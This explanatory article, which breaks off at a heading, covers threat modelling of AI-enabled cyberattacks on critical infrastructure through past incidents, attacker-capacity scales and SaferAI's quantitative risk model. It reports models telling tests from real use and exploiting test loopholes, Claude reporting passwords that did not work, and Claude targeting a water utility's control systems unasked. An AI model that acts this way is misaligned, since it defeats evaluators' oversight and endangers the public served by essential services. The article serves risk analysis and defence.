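# Threat modelling for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

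## What must a threat model of AI-enabled attacks answer?

Threat modelling for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure means estimating how much AI increases the danger to power grids, water supplies, hospitals and other essential services by helping people attack the computers that run them. Attackers targeted these systems long before AI could help them, but general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find weaknesses in real programs and write code that exploits them.

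Several AI companies test their models on tasks of this sort. If a new model solves twice as many of the hacking problems as its predecessor, someone at the company, in a ministry or at a utility must judge whether a town's water or a region's electricity is in more danger than before.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that a weak test result is hard to read as proof that a model is safe, and a strong one as proof that it is too dangerous. One reason is that a test usually measures a few skills, while an attack on infrastructure needs what the study calls a much broader suite of them. Another is that capable and motivated attackers already target these systems. For that reason, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on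 a workshop of US officials, researchers and infrastructure operators, concluded that AI is not necessarily a new threat in itself. Most of the concerns that participants raised about malicious use were about attacks that may be impossible today, or about future attacks being more severe.

Low scores can also mislead. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

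### Two meanings of "threat model"

A water utility engineer's threat model lists who might attack her plant, by which routes, and what defences they would face, so that she can decide what to fix first. In AI risk work, a threat model is a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, and how likely and how large that harm would be. Halstead and Righetti treat the term as close to "risk model". A developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs this broader account, because the model will reach people who might attack any plant. The engineer's version still matters to the analyst, because whether a newly skilled attacker succeeds depends on the routes and defences at real plants.

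A threat model in the AI-risk sense must also define its scope. Halstead and Righetti define theirs by the type of attack, the AI capability that makes it easier, the attackers, and the harm. They study worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The capability is writing unusually powerful attack code, the attackers may be anyone, and the harm is economic damage above $1 billion. They exclude harm to health and attacks that cause physical damage, such as Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid. Their dollar figures therefore cannot simply be used to estimate the risk of a blackout or a contaminated water supply, although their method can be applied to those risks.

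### From office computers to pumps and valves

A 2001 act of the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists sixteen sectors, including energy, water, health care, transport, communications, finance and food.

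All of these sectors use information technology (IT), the computers that handle data such as email, billing, payroll and customer records. Many also depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, like the controller that opens a valve or starts a pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many of the differences between the two to OT's direct effect on the physical world. An OT error can injure people or wreck machinery, so operators put safety first and tend to rank correct, uninterrupted operation above secrecy.

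OT used to be isolated from other systems and ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols. It lost much of that isolation when operators connected it to business systems, allowed remote access and moved to standard computers. NIST therefore recommends firewalls and a buffer network to stop traffic passing directly from the corporate network to the control network. It also recommends separate accounts for each, so that a stolen corporate password doesn't work on the control network.

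An intruder who wants to cause physical effects must usually get through the barriers between the office network and operational technology (OT). *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility in Mexico that took this route. An unidentified attacker compromised the utility's office network, using Anthropic's model Claude for much of the technical work, and then tried to get into OT. According to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a security bulletin for the water sector, Claude identified an interface to the control systems as a valuable target although the attacker had not asked it to look for OT. It then tried passwords against the interface, and they failed. So AI helped with a serious break-in, but the attacker did not get from the office network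 into OT.

A successful login would not have been enough to cause harm either. NIST lists what can go wrong inside OT: altered commands or alarm thresholds that damage equipment, false readings that lead operators to act wrongly, and interference with the systems that protect human life. To cause one of these deliberately, an attacker has to know something about the plant. Operators may also be able to switch to manual control, because NIST advises them to design systems that can move from full automation to manual operation.

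Not every attack follows the office-first route. NIST notes that an attacker who is physically near a plant can also get in through its wireless equipment. Some essential services can fail through an attack on IT alone. A bank, for example, can be disrupted by losing access to its own records.

### Flaws, exploits and what AI adds

Intruders get past barriers by using stolen passwords, deceiving staff, or exploiting software flaws. AI testing has concentrated on software flaws.

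A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens security. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to infect, disrupt or take control of a computer. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit take different skills. The payload is the part of the malicious software that carries out the attacker's aim, such as encrypting the victim's files in a ransomware attack. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability.

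A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists for it, and a zero-day exploit is code that uses such a flaw. Once the vendor learns of the flaw, specialists call it an n-day, after the number of days the vendor has known. It remains dangerous while the vendor writes a patch and users install it. In a plant, that wait includes testing, because NIST advises operators to try patches under field conditions before installing them on control systems.

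Three further terms describe the effect of AI. The baseline is the level of risk when attackers get no significant help from AI, or none beyond what they already have. Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can do because of access to an AI system. Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the AI capability − baseline risk

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between uplift and marginal risk. Suppose attackers try to sabotage one type of plant 50 times a year. They get into the office network in 20 of every 100 attempts, and from there they reach the controls one time in 20. One attempt in 100 therefore succeeds, or one every two years. If an AI system doubles their chance of getting into the office network, two attempts in 100 succeed, or one a year. The marginal risk is one extra success every two years. If the system also drew in twice as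 many attackers, the number of successes would double again without any further gain in skill. But if attackers were already getting into the office network 95 times in 100, the same system could add almost no successes, however well it scored on break-in tests.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the choice of baseline. Halstead and Righetti assume in their baseline that AI stops improving, so it includes whatever help attackers already had from AI in 2025. They compare this with a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers can develop an "elite exploit" with three months of full-time work and AI assistance. They define an elite exploit as one that needs no action by the victim, gives high-level remote control and works on more than 10 million systems. The AI model in this scenario has no safeguards and is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. On their risk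 model, the scenario adds roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm attack. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain, since only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of their survey. With a baseline of no AI at all, the marginal risk would be at least as large. Two studies can therefore agree on the total risk but report different marginal risks.

### RAND's scale of attack operations

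A lone amateur and a national intelligence service gain different things from the same AI system, so analysts need a way to sort attackers. Many use the five-level operational capacity (OC) scale that RAND, a US research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how attackers might steal AI models. The table condenses the full definitions, which RAND reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

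| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
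| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The definitions cover more than money and staff. Operations at OC4 and OC5 also have state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An OC3 operation may be a single disgruntled employee with little money but extensive access. RAND groups such insiders with the criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment.

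The levels describe operations rather than people. A state that can mount an OC5 operation can also mount an OC2 one, and most of its operations will be well below OC5. Halstead and Righetti use the scale to classify attackers, ranking each by the most demanding operation it can carry out. RAND also cautions that the levels are thresholds along a continuum, and that combining funding, skill, access and infrastructure into one scale is a simplification. The simplification is useful for AI because it makes uplift easy to describe. For example, a person with OC2 resources does something that used to take an OC3 team.

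Budgets for the most capable attackers need some care. RAND notes that states build infrastructure and tools once and use them many times, so another attack costs them far less than it would cost an outsider starting from nothing.

### The five things to estimate

To get from a test score to a change in risk, an analyst has to estimate five things.

1. **Who would attack.** This means how many people or groups stand at each level, and how many of them want to do this kind of harm. Ability and willingness differ. A state may be able to black out a rival and prefer not to, and a hobbyist may wish to and be unable. Numbers are scarce even for the head count, which Halstead and Righetti had to take from their own small survey.

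2. **What they can do now.** Some attackers need no help. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment from 2023 that several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American infrastructure. Public records also understate what such agencies can do, because, according to national security experts whom RAND interviewed, the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks never come to light. An analyst who builds a baseline from press reports will probably set it too low for states, and will then credit AI with abilities that they had all along.

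3. **What AI adds.** The estimate has to say which steps of an attack become easier, and for which attackers. Help with a step that already goes well is worth little.

4. **Who gets that AI, and when.** A model that a company keeps behind its own interface, with safeguards, reaches fewer attackers than one that anyone can download. Respondents in the survey by Halstead and Righetti expected safeguards to hold back mainly the less skilled, since more sophisticated attackers could probably get around them.

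5. **What defenders do meanwhile.** A vendor can use the same AI to find and patch its own flaws. That only protects a plant once the patch is installed there, and Crichton and colleagues found large differences in money, staff and expertise between operators, within sectors as well as across them. A large power company and a small-town waterworks will not make equal use of a warning.

The five depend on one another, so an analyst cannot estimate them separately. For example, wider access to AI changes who attacks, how well they do it, and what defenders can do. Even a good estimate leaves open how much added risk is acceptable, and Halstead and Righetti see little consensus on that.

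### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until recently, an analyst could reasonably give the third item a low value. When Halstead and Righetti ran their survey, between July 2025 and January 2026, the leading models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected it in 2029.

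Evidence of real misuse was also growing. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and the ability of AI models to write exploits improved dramatically. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They do not think AI has met their bar, because at the time of writing nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and they had not studied its exploit-writing in depth. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability, with no safeguards, would meet it.

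## What have attacks on infrastructure achieved so far, with and without AI?

Whether AI raises the risk to infrastructure by writing better exploits depends on what attackers could already do, and past attacks are the best evidence of that. For each attack, an analyst wants to know who carried it out, whether they reached operational technology (OT), how many people lost a service, and for how long.

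### Attacks that owed little or nothing to AI

| Attack | Who did it, by the usual attribution | Reached OT? | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | The United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it | Yes | None |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | Yes | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours |
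| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Yes | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Hackers linked to Russia | Yes, the safety system | None; the plant shut down |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | No sign of it | Fuel shortages in several states; pipeline shut for about five days |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Hackers linked to Russian services | Yes | No reported loss of heat or power |

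Of these six, only the two Ukrainian attacks cut off service to the public by operating the controls. In 2015 the intruders took over operators' computers at three electricity distribution companies and used them to open circuit breakers. The outage lasted hours rather than days because crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

The Colonial Pipeline attack had the widest effect on the public. DarkSide encrypted the company's business IT systems, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution.

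Stuxnet and Triton got furthest into the systems that control industrial machinery. Stuxnet was a worm that changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. Triton targeted the equipment that stops a petrochemical process before it becomes dangerous. According to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a Financial Times analysis, Triton could have caused a major accident but unexpectedly made the plant shut down.

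Newsday reports that attackers hit wind and solar farms in Poland, along with combined heat and power plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers, but Polish officials said that supply continued. The same account describes smaller attacks elsewhere in Europe that did have an effect. One on a Danish water utility in 2024 left some houses without water, and one in Norway in April 2025 changed the flow of water from a dam.

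### Knowing which valve to open

Attackers who reach industrial controls often fail to do much with them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers the security firm Kaspersky's round-up of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. Two of the exceptions were aimed at Israel.

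At a food producer, an intruder forced open valves in a refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the firm that handled the response, blames a group directed by the Iranian state. The other attack relied on ZionSiphon, a malicious program designed to raise chlorine levels and pressure at water plants. Its code for spreading by USB stick works, but a mistake in its check for the right target makes it delete itself, and the function that should alter the chemical dosing only adds text to a file.

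Help Net Security attributes the whole difference to knowledge of the machinery. Two cases are too few to establish that, and ZionSiphon also contains a plain programming error that a coding assistant might have caught. But the comparison does suggest checking, in the AI cases, whether AI helped the attackers write the software, understand the plant, or both.

### The summer of 2026

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. One small city, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). By August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, sources told CBS News (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). The Clayton County Water Authority, which serves 300,000 customers near Atlanta, lost pressure and told people to boil their water, then restored service within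 hours. In one Minnesota town the attack shut down the water plant, but the water tower kept the town supplied, according to Stengle and Tucker (*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026).

Investigators at Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension thought the attackers probably aimed to cause a loss of water pressure and then contamination, according to a memo quoted in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026). No contamination followed, but some utilities lost remote control of their equipment and had to operate it by hand, and The Hacker News (2026) also reports flooding.

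US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the government has not formally attributed it. Officials were also wary of a false flag, an attack staged to incriminate someone else.

Lyngaas reports that the attackers broke into programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps and valves, which utilities had left open to the internet. Groups linked to Iran had done this before. In 2023 one of them, CyberAv3ngers, got into water controllers using default passwords. On 7 April 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were already disrupting OT at water systems (EPA, 2026). Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official quoted in CNA's *US cyber defense agency warns hackers are increasingly targeting water systems*,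 thought it highly likely that the Minnesota attacks continued that campaign. If she is right, the July wave was a larger version of something these groups could do without AI.

The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that a small British power plant also shut down for four days that month after a cyberattack, and that the government insisted the wider energy system was never at risk. The claim that Iran was responsible comes from the Telegraph. The government has confirmed the incident but has not attributed it, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

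### When should AI get the blame?

An attacker may use AI without AI having made any difference. The test that matters is counterfactual: what would the same people probably have managed without it? If an analyst could put numbers on the chance of success in each case, the share of the harm that belongs to AI would be:

share due to AI = (chance with AI − chance without AI) ÷ chance with AI

Suppose a gang has a 40% chance of breaking into a hospital's network without AI and a 50% chance with it. If the gang uses AI and gets in, the press will report an AI attack on a hospital, although the gang would have got in without AI in four out of five such cases.

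For a real attack, an analyst can only estimate these two chances from who the attackers were, what they had done before, and whether their methods were already public. The formula also assumes that an attempt is made. AI can lead to attempts that nobody would otherwise have made, or let one team attack more places at once, and both add to the harm even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

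### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, labelled GTG-1002, that Anthropic noticed on its own service in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press summary, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80–90% of the work, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

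This was espionage, and it disrupted no services. It is relevant here because intruders break into an office network in much the same way whether they want documents or access to the control systems.

A group of this kind would probably have broken into some of the same targets without AI, because state-sponsored groups have run such operations for decades. Anthropic said that the attackers relied on freely available hacking tools, that only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

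The gain was probably in labour. The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did rather than the hours of skilled work it saved. If it did measure hours saved, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. But a skilled person might have needed far fewer steps than Claude took, and checking Claude's false claims takes time. Anthropic had no similar operation without AI for comparison.

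### The Mexican water utility

The intrusion in Monterrey, in which Claude pointed the attacker to the control systems and then failed to guess the password, is unusually well documented. In late February 2026 the security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items from it, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as victims besides the utility, while Help Net Security, citing Gambit, gives nine.

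Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools. The main one was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks, collecting passwords and copying data, which Claude kept repairing as parts failed. A separate system for controlling infected machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. OpenAI confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries, and said it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

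What the attacker could have done without Claude differs between the office network and the control system. On the office network, Dragos found only well-documented techniques, and estimates that Claude cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. A competent attacker with more time would probably have got as far without Claude, but an incompetent one might not have, and nobody knows who this attacker was.

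The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT) and had no real knowledge of it, but Claude identified the gateway within hours of entering the office network. Without Claude, this ordinary data thief would probably not have tried to reach the city's pumps. The attempt failed and did not harm the water supply.

Help Net Security's claim that Claude supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare goes beyond the evidence. Recognising a gateway on a network is much easier than knowing which valve positions will wreck a compressor, and because the login failed, the attack never tested whether Claude could help with the valves. Dragos thinks current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but do make those systems easier to notice.

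### The warning about Siemens controllers

Reports that AI-equipped hackers were attacking American energy, water and agriculture come from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the National Security Agency and four other US agencies issued on 19 August 2026. The agencies warn that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers and are disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. They list the main targets as manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

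The agencies report no outage and do not say how many controllers the attackers have entered. They describe the activity as reconnaissance and practice, probably in preparation for later disruption. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* that the hackers were hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", a claim the agencies did not make.

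This warning is also easy to confuse with the July attacks on water systems, and *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) comes close to merging the two. The Hacker News reports that the FBI had seen the July attacks only on two MicroLogix models, which another manufacturer makes. The same people may be behind both, since the agencies had already warned in July that attackers were targeting several brands, including Siemens. Even if they are, that would not show that AI played any part in the loss of pressure in Georgia.

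The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts, but they don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or what the attackers could do before. The claim is plausible, since Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to get hold of the devices or pore over the manuals. But the attacks rely on old weaknesses: known flaws, default passwords and controllers that face the internet. Since at least March, according to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been getting into exposed controllers with the manufacturers' own configuration software and no exploit. AI probably saves attackers the trouble of learning each new make of equipment, which could greatly increase the number of plants they can threaten.

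### French supermarkets

In October 2026 attackers altered refrigeration controls at French supermarkets. Eastern Eye reports that some units warmed to more than 50°C and shops threw away their stock. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the attackers started fires. Both articles are about AI, but neither reports that the attackers used it. Unless investigators find that they did, these attacks belong in the baseline of attacks without AI, along with the one on the Israeli food plant.

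### Why a rising count is weak evidence

Sabotage is too rare to show a trend, but extortion, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand money, is common enough to measure. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's summary of the Financial Times. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, some 40% more than 2025.

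The 2026 count is about what the earlier trend would have produced, so the rise need not be an AI effect. Between 2020 and 2025 the count grew by an average of about 36% a year, and one more year at that rate would have brought it to roughly 9,700. AI may have contributed to the earlier growth, since capable chatbots have been public since late 2022, but the growth began before then.

Much of the growth in cases came from new groups. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114, while the cases per group rose from about 45 to about 62. AI may have helped some of the new groups start, but so may criminals who rent out ready-made ransomware, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures also include victims of every kind, so they are a poor guide to attacks on power and water systems.

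Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange, says that not all of the 2026 cases involved AI and that none of the attacks his team analysed was fully automated. One reason attackers have been slow to use AI for anything exotic, according to Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry worm in 2017, is that they have no need to pay for zero-day exploits when phishing gets them in for free. Better evidence of uplift would be groups with AI outperforming similar groups without it, or people with modest skills completing steps that used to require experts.

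### Who reports, and what they miss

Developers can see only the misuse of their own models. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because the attackers used Claude, but it could not see what they did with other tools. The Monterrey case is known to involve two companies' models only because Gambit found the attacker's files. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer can see the misuse. The number of cases developers report also rises with the effort they put into looking. Anthropic used 37 separate labels for groups or operations in a misuse report of September 2026, but it is unclear how much of that number reflects more misuse and how much reflects more searching.

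Victims often keep quiet about attacks, and governments can be slow to assign blame. The British plant shut down in July, but the public learned of it only in late August, from a newspaper, and nobody outside yet knew what type of plant it was. Denmark blamed Russia for the 2024 attack on its water utility only in December 2025. Victims also struggle to tell whether an intruder used AI. Investigators often have to judge from the style of the code, as with several of the groups in Kaspersky's round-up, and code style is much weaker evidence than the attacker's own files.

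Some security firms recommend what they sell. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, an Illumio executive responds to the Siemens warning by urging more effort on containing breaches, which is Illumio's business. Dragos, which sells monitoring, concluded from Monterrey that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators also need to monitor their OT networks. The advice may still be right, but Dragos deserves more trust when it argues against its own interest, as when it writes that it has not seen AI attack infrastructure autonomously and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype.

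### The British forecast to 2028

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Eastern Eye reports that the forecast appears in the NCSC's annual State of the Cyber Nation report. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a chance of 80–90%.

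The forecast is confident, but it predicts something fairly modest. One attack would fulfil it, whether or not the ransom gang succeeded, and the attack need not touch OT. How easily the forecast is met also depends on what "AI-powered" means. If the term covers any malware that AI helped to write, little new is required, because criminals and spies were already using such code in 2026. Malware that queries an AI model while it runs would be a bigger step.

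The forecast also does not address the marginal risk from AI. Ransomware gangs hit infrastructure before they had AI, as in the Colonial Pipeline attack, so the prediction could come true even if AI caused no extra outages. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also made the bolder claim that the country may face an unprecedented increase in incidents within months, as AI exposes weaknesses that organisations have left unfixed for years. Incident counts could in principle support his claim, but only if they rise well above the existing trend.

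## How is an attack broken into steps and turned into a number?

Incident records are too limited to show how much AI adds to the danger, so some analysts split an attack into pieces that an expert can judge, put a number on each piece with and without AI, and multiply the numbers together. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, made one of the first detailed attempts. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including two on electricity companies.

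### The formula

Their estimate has four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

An actor is one attacker or one group, so a ten-person gang counts as one actor. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that actors and attempts are counted separately because AI could either draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. Expected harm is a long-run average, so $100 million a year could mean that much damage every year or a $1 billion disaster once a decade.

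The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities that each step succeeds. The team takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data, and the techniques attackers use to reach each goal. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds.

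In an example with invented numbers, attackers who want to cut off a town's power get into the office network 90% of the time. From there they gain administrator rights 80% of the time, find the route to operational technology (OT) 50% of the time, get through it 10% of the time, and cause an outage 30% of the time.

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0108, or 1.08%

If an AI system makes getting into OT certain, the attack's chance of success rises tenfold, to 10.8%. If it instead makes the other four steps certain, the chance rises slightly less, to 10%. Analysts call the hardest step, here getting into OT, the bottleneck. High scores on tests of the other steps provide little evidence of how much a system helps with it.

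To get a yearly figure, suppose that 100 groups each try twice a year and that each success costs $50 million:

100 × 2 × 0.0108 × $50 million = $108 million a year

If AI raises each of the four factors by half, 150 groups make three attempts each, with a 1.62% chance of success per attempt and $75 million of damage per success. The total rises to about $547 million, roughly five times as much, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is 5.06. Modest help with several factors can therefore raise the total as much as a breakthrough in one. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates every factor by half gets a total about five times too high.

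### Choosing which attacks to model

There are too many possible attacks to model them all. RAND's five levels of operation, the sixteen sectors on CISA's list and seven common types of attack already give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues kept attacks with historical precedents, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list to nine scenarios, which range from a hobbyist altering invoices to a leading state spying on a weapons manufacturer.

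Two of these rules limit what the results can show. The authors left out attacks where they expected AI to help little, so a rise in risk across most of the nine doesn't show that AI raises the risk of attacks in general. They also judged hobbyists (OC1) generally unable to attack critical infrastructure, so they cannot use their model to test whether AI changes that.

### Estimating the risk without AI

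The next step is to set the baseline, which in this study means a world without useful AI. The example that Murray and colleagues work through in full covers ransomware rather than sabotage. In it, gangs of about ten professionals (OC3) attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, encrypt their data, steal a copy and demand money.

To estimate how many such gangs exist, the authors start with 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, 80 of those gangs target companies of this size, 32 of the 80 both encrypt and steal data, and about 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting software flaws. Their plausible range is 1 to 40.

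They estimated the number of attempts per gang per year in three ways, getting 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number of ransoms a gang would need to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200.

The steps that can fail, with the authors' best guesses, are these:

| ATT&CK tactic | What the gang must do | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through a flaw in a system that faces the internet | 60% |
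| Execution | Run its own code on the victim's computers | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Find the valuable systems and data | 85% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other computers on the network | 65% |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 90% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software inside the network | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 85% |
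| Impact | Encrypt the systems | 80% |

None of these looks like much of an obstacle, but all nine together succeed only 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the average ransom for $165,000, because only about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay around $550,000. The total, with the harm rounded, is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

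Parts of this rest on little evidence. For example, the authors estimated 350 attempts from past successes by assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. Their own later figure of 6.4% would have given about 550, above the 500 they allowed as a maximum.

They also checked the result against recorded ransom payments. The gangs' modelled ransom income, scaled up to all affiliates, is roughly $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The match is fairly good, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled harm, and the check doesn't cover the rest.

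A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities and the reasoning behind them, having falsified three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a mistake that modeller and reviewer have both picked up from the same industry reports.

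### Test scores as a measure of AI ability

The authors then chose benchmarks to measure how capable an AI system is. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers can run on any model and score in the same way. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be closer to what the authors wanted to know, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. The authors kept two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, rejecting most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for marking.

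Cybench has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics and exploitation. Each task's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses in their software. Researchers can ask an AI system to find, exploit or patch each flaw. Murray and colleagues used the finding task, which they consider the hardest. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had an AI model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

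In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By October 2025, when the authors ran their final simulations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic tested it on. On BountyBench, the best published result for finding flaws was 12.5%, by OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model. The authors thought this probably understated the best systems even then, because the benchmark's leaderboard had not kept up with new models.

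To use a score in the risk model, the researchers have to convert it into a single level of ability, defined by the hardest task the system can solve. On BountyBench, Codex had found five flaws, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty out of 47, where 47 is the hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would exceed 113, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

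The two benchmarks also cover some steps badly. Cybench serves as a proxy for lateral movement, although few of its tasks involve more than one server. It also serves as a proxy for ransom negotiation, on the grounds that better encryption might give the gang more leverage. Neither benchmark is built around the controllers that run pumps or circuit breakers.

### What the experts did

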